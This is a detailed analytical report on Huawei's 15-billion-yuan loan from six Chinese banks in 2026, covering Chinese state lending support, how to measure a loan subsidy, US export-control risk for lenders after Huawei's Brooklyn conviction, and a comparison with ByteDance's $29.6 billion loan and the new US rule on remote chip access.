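China's central bank supports technology lending through "relending", in which it lends money at a low rate to commercial banks that have made the types of loan it wants to encourage. Its relending programme for innovation and equipment upgrades has grown to 1.2 trillion yuan, at a rate of 1.25%, according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026). If a bank would otherwise pay 1.75% for its funds, relending saves it 5 million yuan a year on a loan of 1 billion yuan. The bank can pass the saving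 on to the borrower or keep it as profit.

No published account links Huawei's loan to relending. The banks lent offshore, where the HKMA's yuan facility is a more likely source of cheap funds. That facility is not specific to technology.

The government also finances projects through its policy banks. In 2025 it allocated 500 billion yuan in under two months, mainly to technology projects and urban renewal, according to China Daily's *New financial tool spurs tech projects* (2025). The money supported more than 2,300 projects with a planned total cost of about 7 trillion yuan, so it covered around 7% of the cost on average. A China Development Bank vehicle for this type of funding took a 14% stake in Hua Hong's Wuxi company in October 2026.

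Bank of China's programme for AI companies is closer to Huawei's case. In January 2025 the bank promised at least 1 trillion yuan over five years, most of which it expects to get back. The pledge was for "comprehensive financial support", in a statement quoted in Wccftech's *As DeepSeek Rocks the Western Tech Moat, China Pledges 1 Trillion Yuan*, though headlines presented it as new state spending on AI. The support includes property insurance and help with raising money on capital markets, according to ForkLog's *China Allocates $137.5 Billion for AI Race*.

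The programme has grown quickly. Bank of China's *Empowering Innovation through Technology Finance* reports more than 400 billion yuan of credit to 2,300 AI companies, apparently as of June 2025. A year later the bank reported over 640 billion yuan and 5,200 companies, according to 朱琳's *“十五五”开局之年交出稳进提质答卷* (2026). On 21 October 2026, the day before news of Huawei's loan broke, chairman Ge Haijiao put the total above 660 billion yuan, according to 金融界's *中国银行董事长葛海蛟：中行累计为20万家企业提供科技贷款支持* (2026).

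Bank of China's average credit per AI company fell from about 174 million to 123 million yuan over the year to June, so some of the growth came from adding smaller customers or from counting more existing customers as AI companies. The bank does not publish how much of the credit goes to chips or whether Huawei is included. A promotional article on Caixin's website, *中国银行 2026 年中期业绩观察* (2026), uses the bank's data to report over 73 billion yuan of credit to some 260 AI companies expanding abroad. If the six lenders split Huawei's loan equally, Bank of China's share would be 2.5 billion yuan, equal to about 3% of that 73 billion and 0.4% of its total credit to AI companies.

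Official totals for technology lending are too broad to be much use in assessing a single loan. According to Jiang's *Large lenders go all in on tech finance* (2025), the six largest state banks had nearly 23 trillion yuan of technology loans in June 2025. Huawei's loan is less than 0.1% of that. The totals are also hard to compare over time. ICBC reported over 6 trillion yuan of "technology loans" in mid-2025 and 3 trillion of "loans to technology companies" a year later. It had switched to a narrower measure after regulators introduced common definitions, as 吴言 explains in *多家上市银行中报不再单列科技金融贷款规模* (2026).

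### Estimates of state support for Huawei

The largest estimate of state funding for Huawei's chip production comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents US chipmakers. In August 2023, Bloomberg reported that the SIA had warned its members that Huawei was receiving about $30 billion from the central government and Shenzhen. According to the SIA, Huawei had acquired at least two chip plants and was building at least three more, some under other companies' names.

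Press accounts of the warning did not explain how the SIA reached $30 billion, so it is unclear whether the figure consists of grants, share purchases, loans or promises, or how many years it covers. The SIA's members compete with Chinese chipmakers and have an interest in drawing attention to the state support those companies receive, though they may also know a good deal about who is building factories. Huawei did not immediately comment.

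In December 2019 the Wall Street Journal calculated that Huawei had received up to $75 billion in state support. About $46 billion of this was loans, credit lines and other help from state lenders, and most of the rest was tax relief. Huawei replied that it had received no special treatment and that government research grants over the previous ten years came to less than 0.3% of its revenue.

Much of that disagreement is about what counts as state support. Huawei's figure leaves out tax relief and cheap credit. The Journal's total adds the full amount of loans and credit lines to grants, although a company has to repay a loan and may never use a credit line. By that method, the October loan would count as 15 billion yuan of state support even if Huawei paid a market interest rate.

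Huawei's annual accounts list government grants separately. Grants came to 6.55 billion yuan in 2022, about 1% of revenue and roughly twice the 2021 amount. The published figures for the first half of 2026 do not separate grants from other income, so they do not show whether grants rose or fell.

The modest grants do not disprove the SIA's estimate. If Shenzhen pays a separate company to build a factory that will serve Huawei, Huawei benefits without receiving a grant, and the money appears in the other company's accounts.

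### Measuring the subsidy in a loan

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has studied what it calls below-market finance. Its test for a loan separates the money a borrower must repay from the benefit it keeps:

*annual subsidy = principal still owed × (market rate − rate paid)*

The market rate is what a purely commercial lender would charge the same company for a loan of the same length in the same currency. It should reflect the company's own finances, without any expectation that the state would rescue the company, because that expectation is itself a form of support.

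Huawei's rate is not public, so the table assumes a mild discount of half a percentage point and a generous one of 1.5 points. The second is generous because it exceeds the width of the 2.3% to 3.5% range estimated earlier for the loan's rate.

| Assumed gap | Subsidy in first year (million yuan) | Seven-year total, bullet (billion yuan) | Seven-year total, equal instalments (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
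| 0.5 percentage points | 75 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 percentage points | 225 | 1.58 | 0.90 |

Even 225 million yuan a year is small for Huawei. It equals about 3% of the grants in its 2022 accounts, or eight hours of research spending at its early 2026 rate. It would take subsidies on many such loans to change what Huawei can afford. The company already had 220 billion yuan of long-term borrowings at the end of 2025, and an interest rate gap of 1.5 points on all of that would be worth 3.3 billion yuan a year.

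Even if Huawei's rate were published, the size of the subsidy would depend on what a commercial lender would have charged. If Huawei pays 2.5%, the subsidy would be 36 million yuan a year compared with the 2.74% estimated from Meituan's bonds. But US sanctions make Huawei a riskier borrower than Meituan, and if a commercial lender would have charged 4%, the subsidy would be 225 million yuan a year. Comparing the loan with a 5% dollar bond would give 375 million, but most of that reflects the general gap between yuan and dollar interest rates.

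Huawei's other loans are a poor benchmark because the lenders probably included the same state banks. If those banks undercharge Huawei on every loan, comparing the loans won't reveal the subsidy.

The test also works badly when the main benefit is getting a loan at all. If no commercial bank would give Huawei a seven-year loan, there is no market rate to put into the formula, and state control of the lenders would matter much more than a small discount.

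### Industrial policy or ordinary lending?

One reason to see the loan as industrial policy is that the state controls the three named banks. All three are also paying into Big Fund III, and Bank of China has an official programme for AI companies. Alecci reports that ICBC bypassed its usual checks for Huawei in 2019, so the company may be able to expect special treatment from at least one of them. On this view, the banks needed no order to lend, because they already knew that the government wanted Huawei to have the money.

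A bank with no political aims could also have wanted Huawei as a customer. The company is large and profitable, and foreign banks lent to it readily before the US restrictions. Chinese banks also charged a higher price in July 2019, which is hard to explain if their purpose was to lend cheaply.

A low rate in 2026 would not prove favouritism either, because Bank of China is lending cheaply to many of its customers. Its net interest margin, roughly the difference between what it earns on its assets and what it pays for its funds, was only 1.27% in the first half of the year.

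The two views are largely compatible. Policy may explain why state banks were eager to make a seven-year loan to an AI chip company, while commercial judgement set the price. The evidence that politics influenced the choice of borrower is fairly strong, but there is almost no direct evidence that Huawei paid less than it should have.

Huawei reportedly approached multinational banks before it chose the Chinese group. If they quoted a rate for the same loan, that rate would be the best available benchmark for judging whether the loan is a subsidy, though it would probably include an extra charge for the legal risk of lending to Huawei.

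## US export rules, the Brooklyn trial and the risk to foreign banks

US law does not forbid banks to lend to Huawei, but it does forbid anyone to finance specific goods while knowing that someone has broken US export rules in making or moving them. Those goods may well include Ascend chips. A bank's legal risk in the October loan therefore depends mainly on what the money was for and what the bank knew.

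### The Entity List and the 2020 rule

The Entity List covers goods, software and technology but not money, so a bank can hold Huawei's accounts, move its payments and lend to it. Huawei is not on the US Treasury's separate and much harsher list of "specially designated nationals". American firms must freeze the property of those on that list and may not deal with them.

At first the Entity List left a large gap, because chips that a foundry in Taiwan made for Huawei on American machines did not count as American goods. The Commerce Department closed most of it in 2020. A foreign-made chip now falls under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if its maker used certain American technology, or equipment derived from it, and the chip is going to Huawei or into a Huawei product. The maker then needs a US licence to deliver it, even if the chip never leaves China.

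SMIC makes the Ascend dies partly on machines that contain American technology, so it probably needs a licence to deliver the dies to Huawei. Without one, each delivery would break US export rules.

### Limits on American investors

Separately, an executive order of June 2021 bars US persons from buying or selling publicly traded securities of Huawei Technologies or its parent. Huawei has no listed shares, so in practice the ban mainly affects its bonds. It does not normally cover private bank loans. In 2023 a US appeals court held that notes from another borrower's syndicated loan were not securities.

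A Treasury rule in force since January 2025 also restricts American investment in Chinese AI and advanced chips. It covers a loan only if the lender gets rights similar to an owner's, such as a share of the profits or a seat on the board. An American bank could probably have joined an ordinary loan to Huawei without breaching either rule.

### General Prohibition 10

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the export rules, bases them on ten general prohibitions. The first nine cover fairly specific activities, while the law firm GW Thompson Law calls the tenth "open-ended and expansive". General Prohibition 10 lists some 16 things that nobody may do with an item connected to a violation, including selling, storing, using and financing it. Financing was already on the list in the 2010 edition from the US government's printing office (GPO, 2010).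 The list also includes "loan", meaning lending the item itself.

To hold a bank liable, BIS has to show that the item falls under the EAR, that there is a past, present or intended violation connected with it, and that the bank financed the item knowing this. BIS's current text of a parallel ban expressly includes items transferred within a country, which matters for Ascend dies because they go from one Chinese company to another.

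Under these rules, "knowledge" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a bank deliberately avoids finding out.

The prohibition applies to banks wherever they are located or headquartered, as the law firm Locke Lord explains in *BIS Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions on Best Practices for Compliance* (2024). In principle, it covers a Singaporean bank that lends yuan to a company in Shenzhen.

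BIS pursued exporters first, then freight forwarders and distributors, and only years later the banks that financed the trade, according to Gibson Dunn's *US Department of Commerce Provides More Prescriptive Guidance for Financial Institutions*. In October 2024 it issued its first guidance to financial institutions. The guidance recommended that they check new customers, monitor transactions and look more closely at those involving sensitive goods or restricted companies, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. BIS issues guidance on export control best practices for financial institutions*.

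The guidance added no new regulation, but Davis Polk's *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions* describes it as a significant expansion of what BIS expects from banks. The guidance also appears to be the first formal indication that BIS could penalise banks directly, including non-US ones, according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance*. Law firms sell advice on such risks, so they have some interest in emphasising them. No available source reports that BIS has penalised a bank for lending to Huawei.

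### The guidance on Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025 BIS applied General Prohibition 10 to Chinese AI chips. It named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and warned that their designers or manufacturers had probably broken US export rules. It advised anyone planning to deal in such chips to confirm with the supplier that licences existed for sending the design to the foundry and for delivering the finished chip.

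The department originally said in a press release that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US rules. Within days it replaced this with a milder warning about the risks. Neither version changed the law, but the guidance made it much harder for a bank to argue that it did not know Ascend production might involve a violation.

BIS issued the guidance before Huawei announced the Ascend 950, but the same reasoning very likely applies. The guidance concerned Chinese chips that scored above a performance threshold, the main one being 4,800. BIS calculates the score by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. The 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so it scores about 8,000.

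In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have covered more of Huawei's subsidiaries. That November, it suspended the extension for a year, so the extension was not in force when news of the loan broke. BIS's rule on remote access to chips came in November 2026, after the loan.

### A bank with a New York branch

Suppose Huawei asks a European bank with a New York branch for 1 billion yuan to make Ascend 950DTs, and the bank agrees to pay SMIC's invoices directly. The bank's own records would then identify the particular wafers it is financing. Its compliance staff know from the May 2025 guidance that SMIC may well lack a licence. If the bank asks for proof of one, receives none and lends anyway, BIS has a strong case. Failing to ask would not help, because BIS could treat that as deliberate avoidance.

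If the bank lent the same sum for general corporate purposes, the money would go into Huawei's account and Huawei would spend it on wages, phone parts and research. BIS would then struggle to show that the bank had financed any particular chip. But the broad wording would not fully protect the bank if Huawei had presented the loan to it as a way to pay for Ascend wafers, because the bank's files would show what it knew.

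A cautious bank could also make Huawei promise not to spend the money on anything that would break US export rules. Huawei could still buy wafers with its own cash. But the promise would help the bank, because its liability depends on what it financed and what it knew.

The ratings in the table are judgements based on the text of the prohibition, not on past cases.

| Type of loan | Evidence linking the bank to particular chips | Risk under General Prohibition 10 |
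|---|---|---|
| The bank pays the foundry's invoices | Its own payment records | High |
| Purpose is "AI chips and general purposes" | The stated purpose, but no identifiable items | Uncertain |
| General purposes only | Anything Huawei told the bank during the talks | Fairly low |
| General purposes, with a promise not to breach US export rules | Signs that the promise was false | Low, if the bank has good reason to believe the promise |

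The conflicting accounts of the October loan therefore matter legally. 信報財經新聞 mentions both AI chips and general purposes, which puts the loan in the second row. 观察者网 mentions only general purposes, which puts it in one of the lower two. The banks' knowledge of the intended spending would matter more than either description.

General Prohibition 10 would apply to the European bank even without a New York branch, but the branch makes enforcement much easier because it gives the bank assets, staff and a licence in the United States. An administrative penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, or 2 billion yuan for this loan, and people who wilfully break the rules can go to prison.

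### What Huawei told its banks about Iran

A bank that relies on Huawei's promises also has to consider whether it can believe them. The criminal trial in Brooklyn was partly about what Huawei had told earlier lenders.

The case concerned Skycom, a Hong Kong company that did business in Iran. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei secretly controlled Skycom and used it to sell equipment to Iran in violation of US sanctions. Huawei denied news reports linking it to sales of surveillance equipment there. Senior bankers testified that HSBC and Standard Chartered, two of Huawei's largest international banks, kept it as a client after the denial (MLex, *HSBC, StanChart kept Huawei as client after it denied Iran reports*).

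HSBC had particular reason to ask questions because in December 2012 it had agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion over money laundering and sanctions failures. In 2013 Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, met an HSBC executive and gave him assurances about Iran. The executive told the jury that he believed at the time that Huawei's business there was legitimate, according to Law360's *Ex-HSBC Exec Tells Jury Huawei CFO Vouched For Iran Biz*. HSBC later joined Huawei's syndicated loans of 2014 and 2015.

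Meng admitted in 2021 that her account had been untrue. She had described Skycom as a business partner and said that Huawei complied with sanctions, although Huawei controlled Skycom. She made the admission as part of a deal in which US prosecutors agreed to drop the charges against her. MLex's *US jury hears Huawei finance chief's bank fraud admission at company's trial* reports that a former FBI agent read the admission aloud at the trial. US prosecutors said in 2021 that Skycom had sent about $100 million through HSBC for its Iranian work, in dollar payments that passed through the United States.

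Other testimony supported the claim that Skycom was not independent. An engineer employed by Skycom said that he had really worked for Huawei, on projects for the Iranian government, according to Law360's *USA v. Huawei Technologies Co., LTD*.

Huawei's lawyers argued that the banks had not been deceived because they already knew about the company's Iranian business. They showed the jury many documents suggesting that HSBC and Standard Chartered were well aware of it, according to Law360's *Huawei's Iran Dealings Were No Secret To Banks, Jury Hears*. At the 8 October hearing, they also raised the question of how banks ensure they comply with sanctions, 星島日報's *華為案續審3證人出庭作證* (2026) reported.

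This defence should worry any bank that lends to Huawei. Prosecutors describe the banks as victims, but a bank that knew what the payments were for could itself have broken the law. Under General Prohibition 10, too, a bank that Huawei had misled would be in a safer legal position than one that knew the truth.

### The verdict

The case reached a jury almost eight years after prosecutors unsealed the first indictment. In 2020 they expanded it to 16 counts, adding racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Telecommunications Conglomerate Huawei and Subsidiaries Charged in Racketeering Conspiracy*. Judge Ann Donnelly refused to dismiss the case in July 2025, calling Huawei's arguments premature, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Twelve counts remained when the trial opened in September 2026. Silverman (2026), in *US prosecutors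 accuse Huawei of ‘far-reaching criminal scheme’ spanning decades*, reported that prosecutors described crime as an "important business strategy" for Huawei, while its lawyers called the allegations "disconnected incidents".

On 24 November the jury convicted Huawei on ten counts and acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Prosecutors had called more than 60 witnesses and the defence 15 (Freifeld, 2026, *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*). The convictions include bank fraud, wire fraud, sanctions violations, money laundering conspiracy and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and the jury also convicted three subsidiaries (The Jerusalem Post, *Chinese tech giant Huawei convicted in US over Iran sanctions, espionage, fraud*). Juries do not give reasons, but the bank fraud convictions suggest that this one did not accept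 that the banks had known everything.

Huawei's lawyer Brian Heberlig said the company fully expects to appeal. Ganglani reports that Huawei said the racketeering acquittal confirmed that those allegations lacked a factual basis, and called the other charges equally meritless. The acquittal is a success for Huawei, since prosecutors used the racketeering charge to portray the whole company as a criminal enterprise, but it does not weaken the bank fraud convictions, which concern lenders most.

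Donnelly is due to sentence Huawei on 14 September 2027 and can order fines, forfeiture and repayment to victims. Penalties could run to billions of dollars, according to *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026), which does not explain the estimate. Each billion dollars is about 6.7 billion yuan, or a tenth of Huawei's 2025 net profit. A $5 billion penalty would be about a fifth of the cash Huawei held at the end of June, so the sentence alone is unlikely to stop it from repaying its banks.

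News of the loan came about a month before the verdict, so the six banks agreed to lend without knowing the outcome. Loan contracts often require a borrower to disclose serious lawsuits and to promise that it complies with sanctions. If Huawei's contract has such terms, the banks may have accepted an exception for the Brooklyn case, because otherwise a conviction could have put the company in breach within weeks. The verdict does not make lending to Huawei illegal, but it gives compliance officers a strong reason to ask for evidence beyond Huawei's own assurances.

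### ICBC's transfer for Huawei

In September 2026, shortly after the trial began, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the investigation that revealed ICBC had transferred $1.3 billion for Huawei in February 2019. Headlines rounded the sum down to $1 billion.

The evidence comes from 4.8 million confidential ICBC records covering 20 years, including customer files, minutes and internal emails. Silverman reports that staff sent the money to a branch in China. Starkman, Alecci and Reddy (2026) report in *About the China Capital investigation* that ICBC London's financial crime unit learned of the transfer only afterwards, which led to recriminations inside the bank. Such records are stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts of the 2026 loan.

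The transfer was legal, and the records do not prove that Huawei was hiding the money from US prosecutors. But they suggest that some ICBC managers were willing to withhold information from their own compliance staff to help Huawei. A bank that did the same with a loan for chips could struggle to show that it had acted in good faith.

Huawei has denied wrongdoing in the US case. Alicia Kearns, a Conservative MP, asked the British government whether ICBC had used its London operations to advance the Chinese Communist Party's priorities. The Foreign Office replied on 4 November that the government does not comment on specific assessments, according to UK Parliament's *China* (2026).

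### Chinese banks and the dollar

Large Chinese banks are exposed to US penalties mainly because they handle dollars. When a bank in Hong Kong sends dollars to a bank in Singapore, the payment passes between accounts that the two hold at banks in the United States, usually in New York. This process, called clearing, can bring a payment under US jurisdiction even if neither the sender nor the recipient is American. Skycom's payments became part of a US criminal case in this way.

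ICBC, Bank of China and China Construction Bank have branches in New York, where US regulators can fine them, restrict their business or revoke their licences. In January 2024 ICBC agreed to pay about $32 million to settle cases brought by the Federal Reserve and New York's financial regulator. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), one complaint began when a foreign regulator asked whether an employee or the New York branch was under investigation. ICBC sought US permission to share confidential supervisory information in reply, but shared the information before getting permission.

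ICIJ counted at least $96 million in penalties and adverse court rulings against ICBC in eight jurisdictions since 2014. Fines of that size hardly matter to the bank, whose assets exceed $8 trillion, according to Alecci's *Frequently asked questions about the China Capital investigation* (2026).

Losing access to dollars would be far more serious. The United States cut off Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank, in 2012 because of its dealings with Iranian banks. Cutting off ICBC would disrupt trade around the world and hurt American companies, so the largest Chinese banks can reasonably doubt that Washington would do it over one loan to Huawei. A smaller lender has less protection, which may matter for the three unnamed banks in the October loan.

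A yuan loan reduces this risk because the payments can clear in Hong Kong without going through a US bank. Starkman and colleagues report that ICIJ records show ICBC staff discussing how to finance Nornickel, a Russian mining company, in yuan to avoid dollar transactions. But those discussions are weak evidence about Huawei's motive, since low interest rates and the company's yuan income explain the choice. The currency also doesn't affect whether General Prohibition 10 applies, which depends on the goods the bank finances.

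### Why global banks did not join

No source found so far explains why the multinational banks that Huawei reportedly sounded out did not join the loan. Legal risk may have kept them away, but that is an inference.

It is plausible, because legal caution contributed to foreign banks' reluctance in 2019, when a banker in Hong Kong cited the US ban. Since then BIS has warned banks that it may act against them and has declared much of the Ascend line suspect. In October 2026 a bank would also have been considering a loan to a company on trial for bank fraud.

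Even a small legal risk could outweigh a bank's profit on the loan. If a global bank had lent 2.5 billion yuan, one-sixth of the total, at the margin of 130 basis points Huawei offered for five-year borrowing in July 2019, it would have earned 32.5 million yuan a year, or about 228 million over seven years if Huawei repaid the principal at the end. A penalty of twice the bank's share would be 5 billion yuan. The bank would expect to lose money if it put the chance of such a penalty above about 4.6%, even before counting the cost of staff and capital and possible damage to its dollar business. A maximum penalty for a general-purpose loan is very unlikely, so a bank could reasonably have decided to lend or to decline.

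Price and currency could explain the outcome even if legal risk played no part. Chinese banks have large yuan deposits and close ties to Huawei, and may simply have offered a lower rate. A global bank with few yuan deposits would have had to borrow yuan or swap dollars for them, which adds to its costs. The talks were also only exploratory, so some banks may never have made Huawei an offer.

Legal risk probably explains the absence of banks with large American businesses better than price does, since they have the most to lose and a loan this size would earn them little. For Asian banks with small US operations, price may have mattered more. If any global bank's compliance department had approved the loan and Huawei had then chosen a cheaper Chinese offer, legal risk would not explain that bank's absence.

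In May 2025, after the US guidance on Ascend chips, China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped carry out the US measures might be breaking Chinese law. A bank with customers in China would therefore take a risk by saying publicly that it had turned Huawei down because of US export rules.

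## ByteDance's $29.6 billion loan: when global banks do lend

Seven weeks before news of Huawei's loan broke, ByteDance, the Beijing company that developed TikTok, lined up a loan 13 times as large. Nearly 30 banks took part, and Citigroup and JPMorgan, two of the biggest American banks, were among the coordinators. Global banks were still willing to lend to a Chinese company with expensive AI plans.

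### What ByteDance borrowed

ByteDance was in early talks with banks in June to borrow about $20 billion, according to *ByteDance Seeks $20 Billion In Its Largest-Ever Offshore Loan* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by Deccan Chronicle. Banks offered more than $30 billion, so ByteDance raised the amount to $29.6 billion, according to The News International's *TikTok owner ByteDance finalizes $29.6 billion loan amid AI growth drive* (2026).

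The loan runs for three years and can be extended to five. ByteDance will initially pay 68 basis points over SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans backed by US government bonds. It paid 85 basis points on a $10.8 billion offshore loan in 2024. The lower margin saves it about $50 million a year on the new loan. Huawei offered banks 130 basis points on a five-year loan in July 2019, though that loan was in another currency and seven years earlier.

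The loan is also unsecured, so the banks have no claim on particular assets if ByteDance fails to pay. One source told reporters that the banks were "counting purely on ByteDance's name". A bank that lends $1 billion at that margin receives only $6.8 million a year before its own costs. Banks sometimes accept thin margins to win better-paid work from a borrower later, such as arranging a share sale, but no available report gives that as the reason here.

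The News International described the loan as final on 4 September. The same day, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) reported that the parties had not yet signed and banks were still confirming their shares, so the terms could still have changed slightly.

ByteDance's stated reason for borrowing is general corporate purposes, which is as vague as it was for Huawei. TechNode also reports that the company was considering raising its 2026 capital spending to as much as $70 billion, mostly for data centres and other AI infrastructure. The loan would cover 42% of that maximum. AI is a likely use of the money, but the stated purpose does not commit the company to it.

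| | ByteDance, September 2026 | Huawei, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $29.6 billion | 15 billion yuan (about $2.25 billion) |
| Currency | US dollars | Offshore yuan |
| Tenor | 3 years, extendable to 5 | 7 years |
| Lenders | Nearly 30 banks, coordinated by Citigroup, JPMorgan and others | 6 Chinese banks, 3 of them named |
| Security | None | Not public |
| Margin | 68 basis points over SOFR at first | Not public |
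| Use of funds | General corporate purposes | General corporate purposes and, in some accounts, AI chips |

One advantage of Huawei's loan is that it runs until 2033, while ByteDance must repay or refinance its loan by 2031 at the latest. If the extension needs the banks' consent, which is unclear from the reports, ByteDance could have to do so in 2029, under whatever US rules apply then.

### Why banks treat the two companies differently

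The clearest difference from Huawei is legal. ByteDance is not on the Entity List and was not on trial for bank fraud when it sought the loan. American suppliers need a licence to ship advanced chips to any Chinese company, including ByteDance. But the US government has cleared ByteDance and about nine other Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*.

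TikTok earns money abroad, which makes a dollar loan easier for ByteDance to repay and helps to explain its choice of currency. But Huawei earns revenue abroad too, about 30% of its total, and global banks lent to it until 2018, so foreign income does not explain why they stopped.

The two companies also spend on AI in different ways. ByteDance buys or rents computing power to run its apps and train its models, so it can choose among suppliers. Huawei makes the chips, and US officials suspect that making them breaks export rules. A bank that finances Huawei's chip business is therefore much closer to the suspected violation than one that lends to ByteDance.

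ByteDance's lenders face some of that risk, because the company reportedly planned to order Ascend chips too. But a general-purpose loan of $29.6 billion would be very hard to tie to a particular purchase.

### The US rule on rented computing

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not import. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the US Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export. Alibaba and ByteDance took advantage of this to train models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

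The new rule largely closes this loophole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The requirement still applies if a foreign subsidiary signs the contract, as long as its ultimate parent is based in China. Officials will judge each licence application individually.

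The threshold for "significant" is quite low. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS also used in its guidance on Ascend chips. An Nvidia B300 scores about 54,000, so around 220 chips, or roughly three standard racks, would reach the threshold. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading the chips over several linked sites, because the rule adds the sites together.

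The rule also covers data centres that already have their chips. If one starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, it then needs a licence. Those that were already doing so before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one, or they risk being cut off from future chips.

Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, unless the buyer has an American parent company and the supplier reports the sale. The US government considers these countries more likely than others to let chips leak to China.

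The licence for serving Chinese companies is not required for "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user. This exception could matter a good deal to ByteDance, which may be able to keep renting chips without a licence for TikTok's video feed, but not to train a large language model. The operator of a data centre that does both would have to be able to show which chips are used for each task.

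The interim rule is in force, but the department is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so details such as the threshold may change.

### Loans on hold

The rule affects banks, even though it lets them lend to data centres, because a data centre usually repays its loan from customers' rent. Without a licence, the data centre may have no chips to rent out but still owe money for construction, reserved power and interest.

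*US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 25 November that lenders had delayed or were re-examining four loans totalling $7.8 billion. CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), a Chinese summary of what appears to be the same report, lists the amount of each loan.

| Borrower | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, owned by Bain Capital | $6.6 billion | Some lenders held off for further checks |
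| Aolani, a Singapore cloud company | $480 million | Several banks are reconsidering |
| Digital Halo, backed by Partners Group | $372 million | One bank dropped out |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | A private credit fund dropped out |

Bridge and Aolani get business from ByteDance, and Digital Halo serves Alibaba. Bridge's loan makes up 85% of the $7.8 billion total. No one has reported a cancellation.

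Reuters reported a fifth case in a December article, republished as AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). Zankore, an Indonesian company that plans to rent out Nvidia chips, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September. Its lenders, including Citigroup and the Dutch bank ING, are now asking whether the chips can legally go to Indonesia. Their effort to bring in more banks has stalled, and Zankore has not drawn any of the money. Lenders are also asking whether PaleBlueDot, a Californian firm seeking about $600 million, needs a licence for a site in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu.

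Banks have begun to write US export rules into their loan contracts. Citigroup and JPMorgan, which had just helped arrange ByteDance's loan, added a clause to Bridge's draft agreement that makes the borrower responsible for complying with US export controls and the Entity List. The clause is more specific than the usual promise to respect sanctions. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a breach could let the banks declare a default, which normally allows lenders to demand early repayment.

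The Bridge clause may not be typical, because the banks had a reason to be careful with this borrower. Bridge used to sell computing power to Megaspeed, a company that the US government is investigating over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies the allegation. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg that their firms had not changed their terms, and said American banks had more to lose.

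Lenders may also protect themselves by asking borrowers to show a US licence before they can draw money for chips, Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters. Data centres may in turn ask their customers to say who will use the computing power, and require them to report any change of owner. Two of Reuters' sources said that if the licence does not come, lenders may cancel a loan that the borrower has signed but not drawn.

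Some of this caution predates the rule. In January, at least nine bankers at global lenders were already worried about financing Chinese access to American chips, according to Bloomberg's *Asia Bankers Fear US Scrutiny of Loans Involving Chips, China* (2026). ByteDance still got its loan eight months later, which suggests that banks were more nervous about particular data centres than about the company that rents from them.

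Borrowers in Asia and the Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December, 45% more than in 2025, according to Dealogic data cited by Reuters. But they raised most of that money before the rule, so the total is a poor guide to 2027. Bankers in Singapore expect loans for AI chips in Southeast Asia to slow for six to twelve months, Faisal reports.

### Do such rules push Chinese companies towards Huawei?

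Many argue that US restrictions drive Chinese AI companies to buy Huawei's chips and borrow from Chinese banks. The argument is somewhat persuasive on chips. Garcia Herrero (2026) notes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the market for rented computing in Southeast Asia. If they lose much of that computing power, they will have to replace it, and Chinese chips are the obvious substitute. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs made by foreign foundries such as TSMC and Samsung.

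But Beijing was already steering companies away from Nvidia before the rule existed. Chinese regulators barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, according to The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips The Information reports*. The H200 case is even stronger evidence, because the US government had approved the sales, yet no chips had shipped when The Decoder reported on them. The US commerce secretary said that Beijing was blocking them to protect its own chip industry. A looser American policy therefore did not bring customers inside China back to Nvidia. Companies could get around both governments' restrictions by renting chips abroad, and the new rule probably makes the most difference to those rentals.

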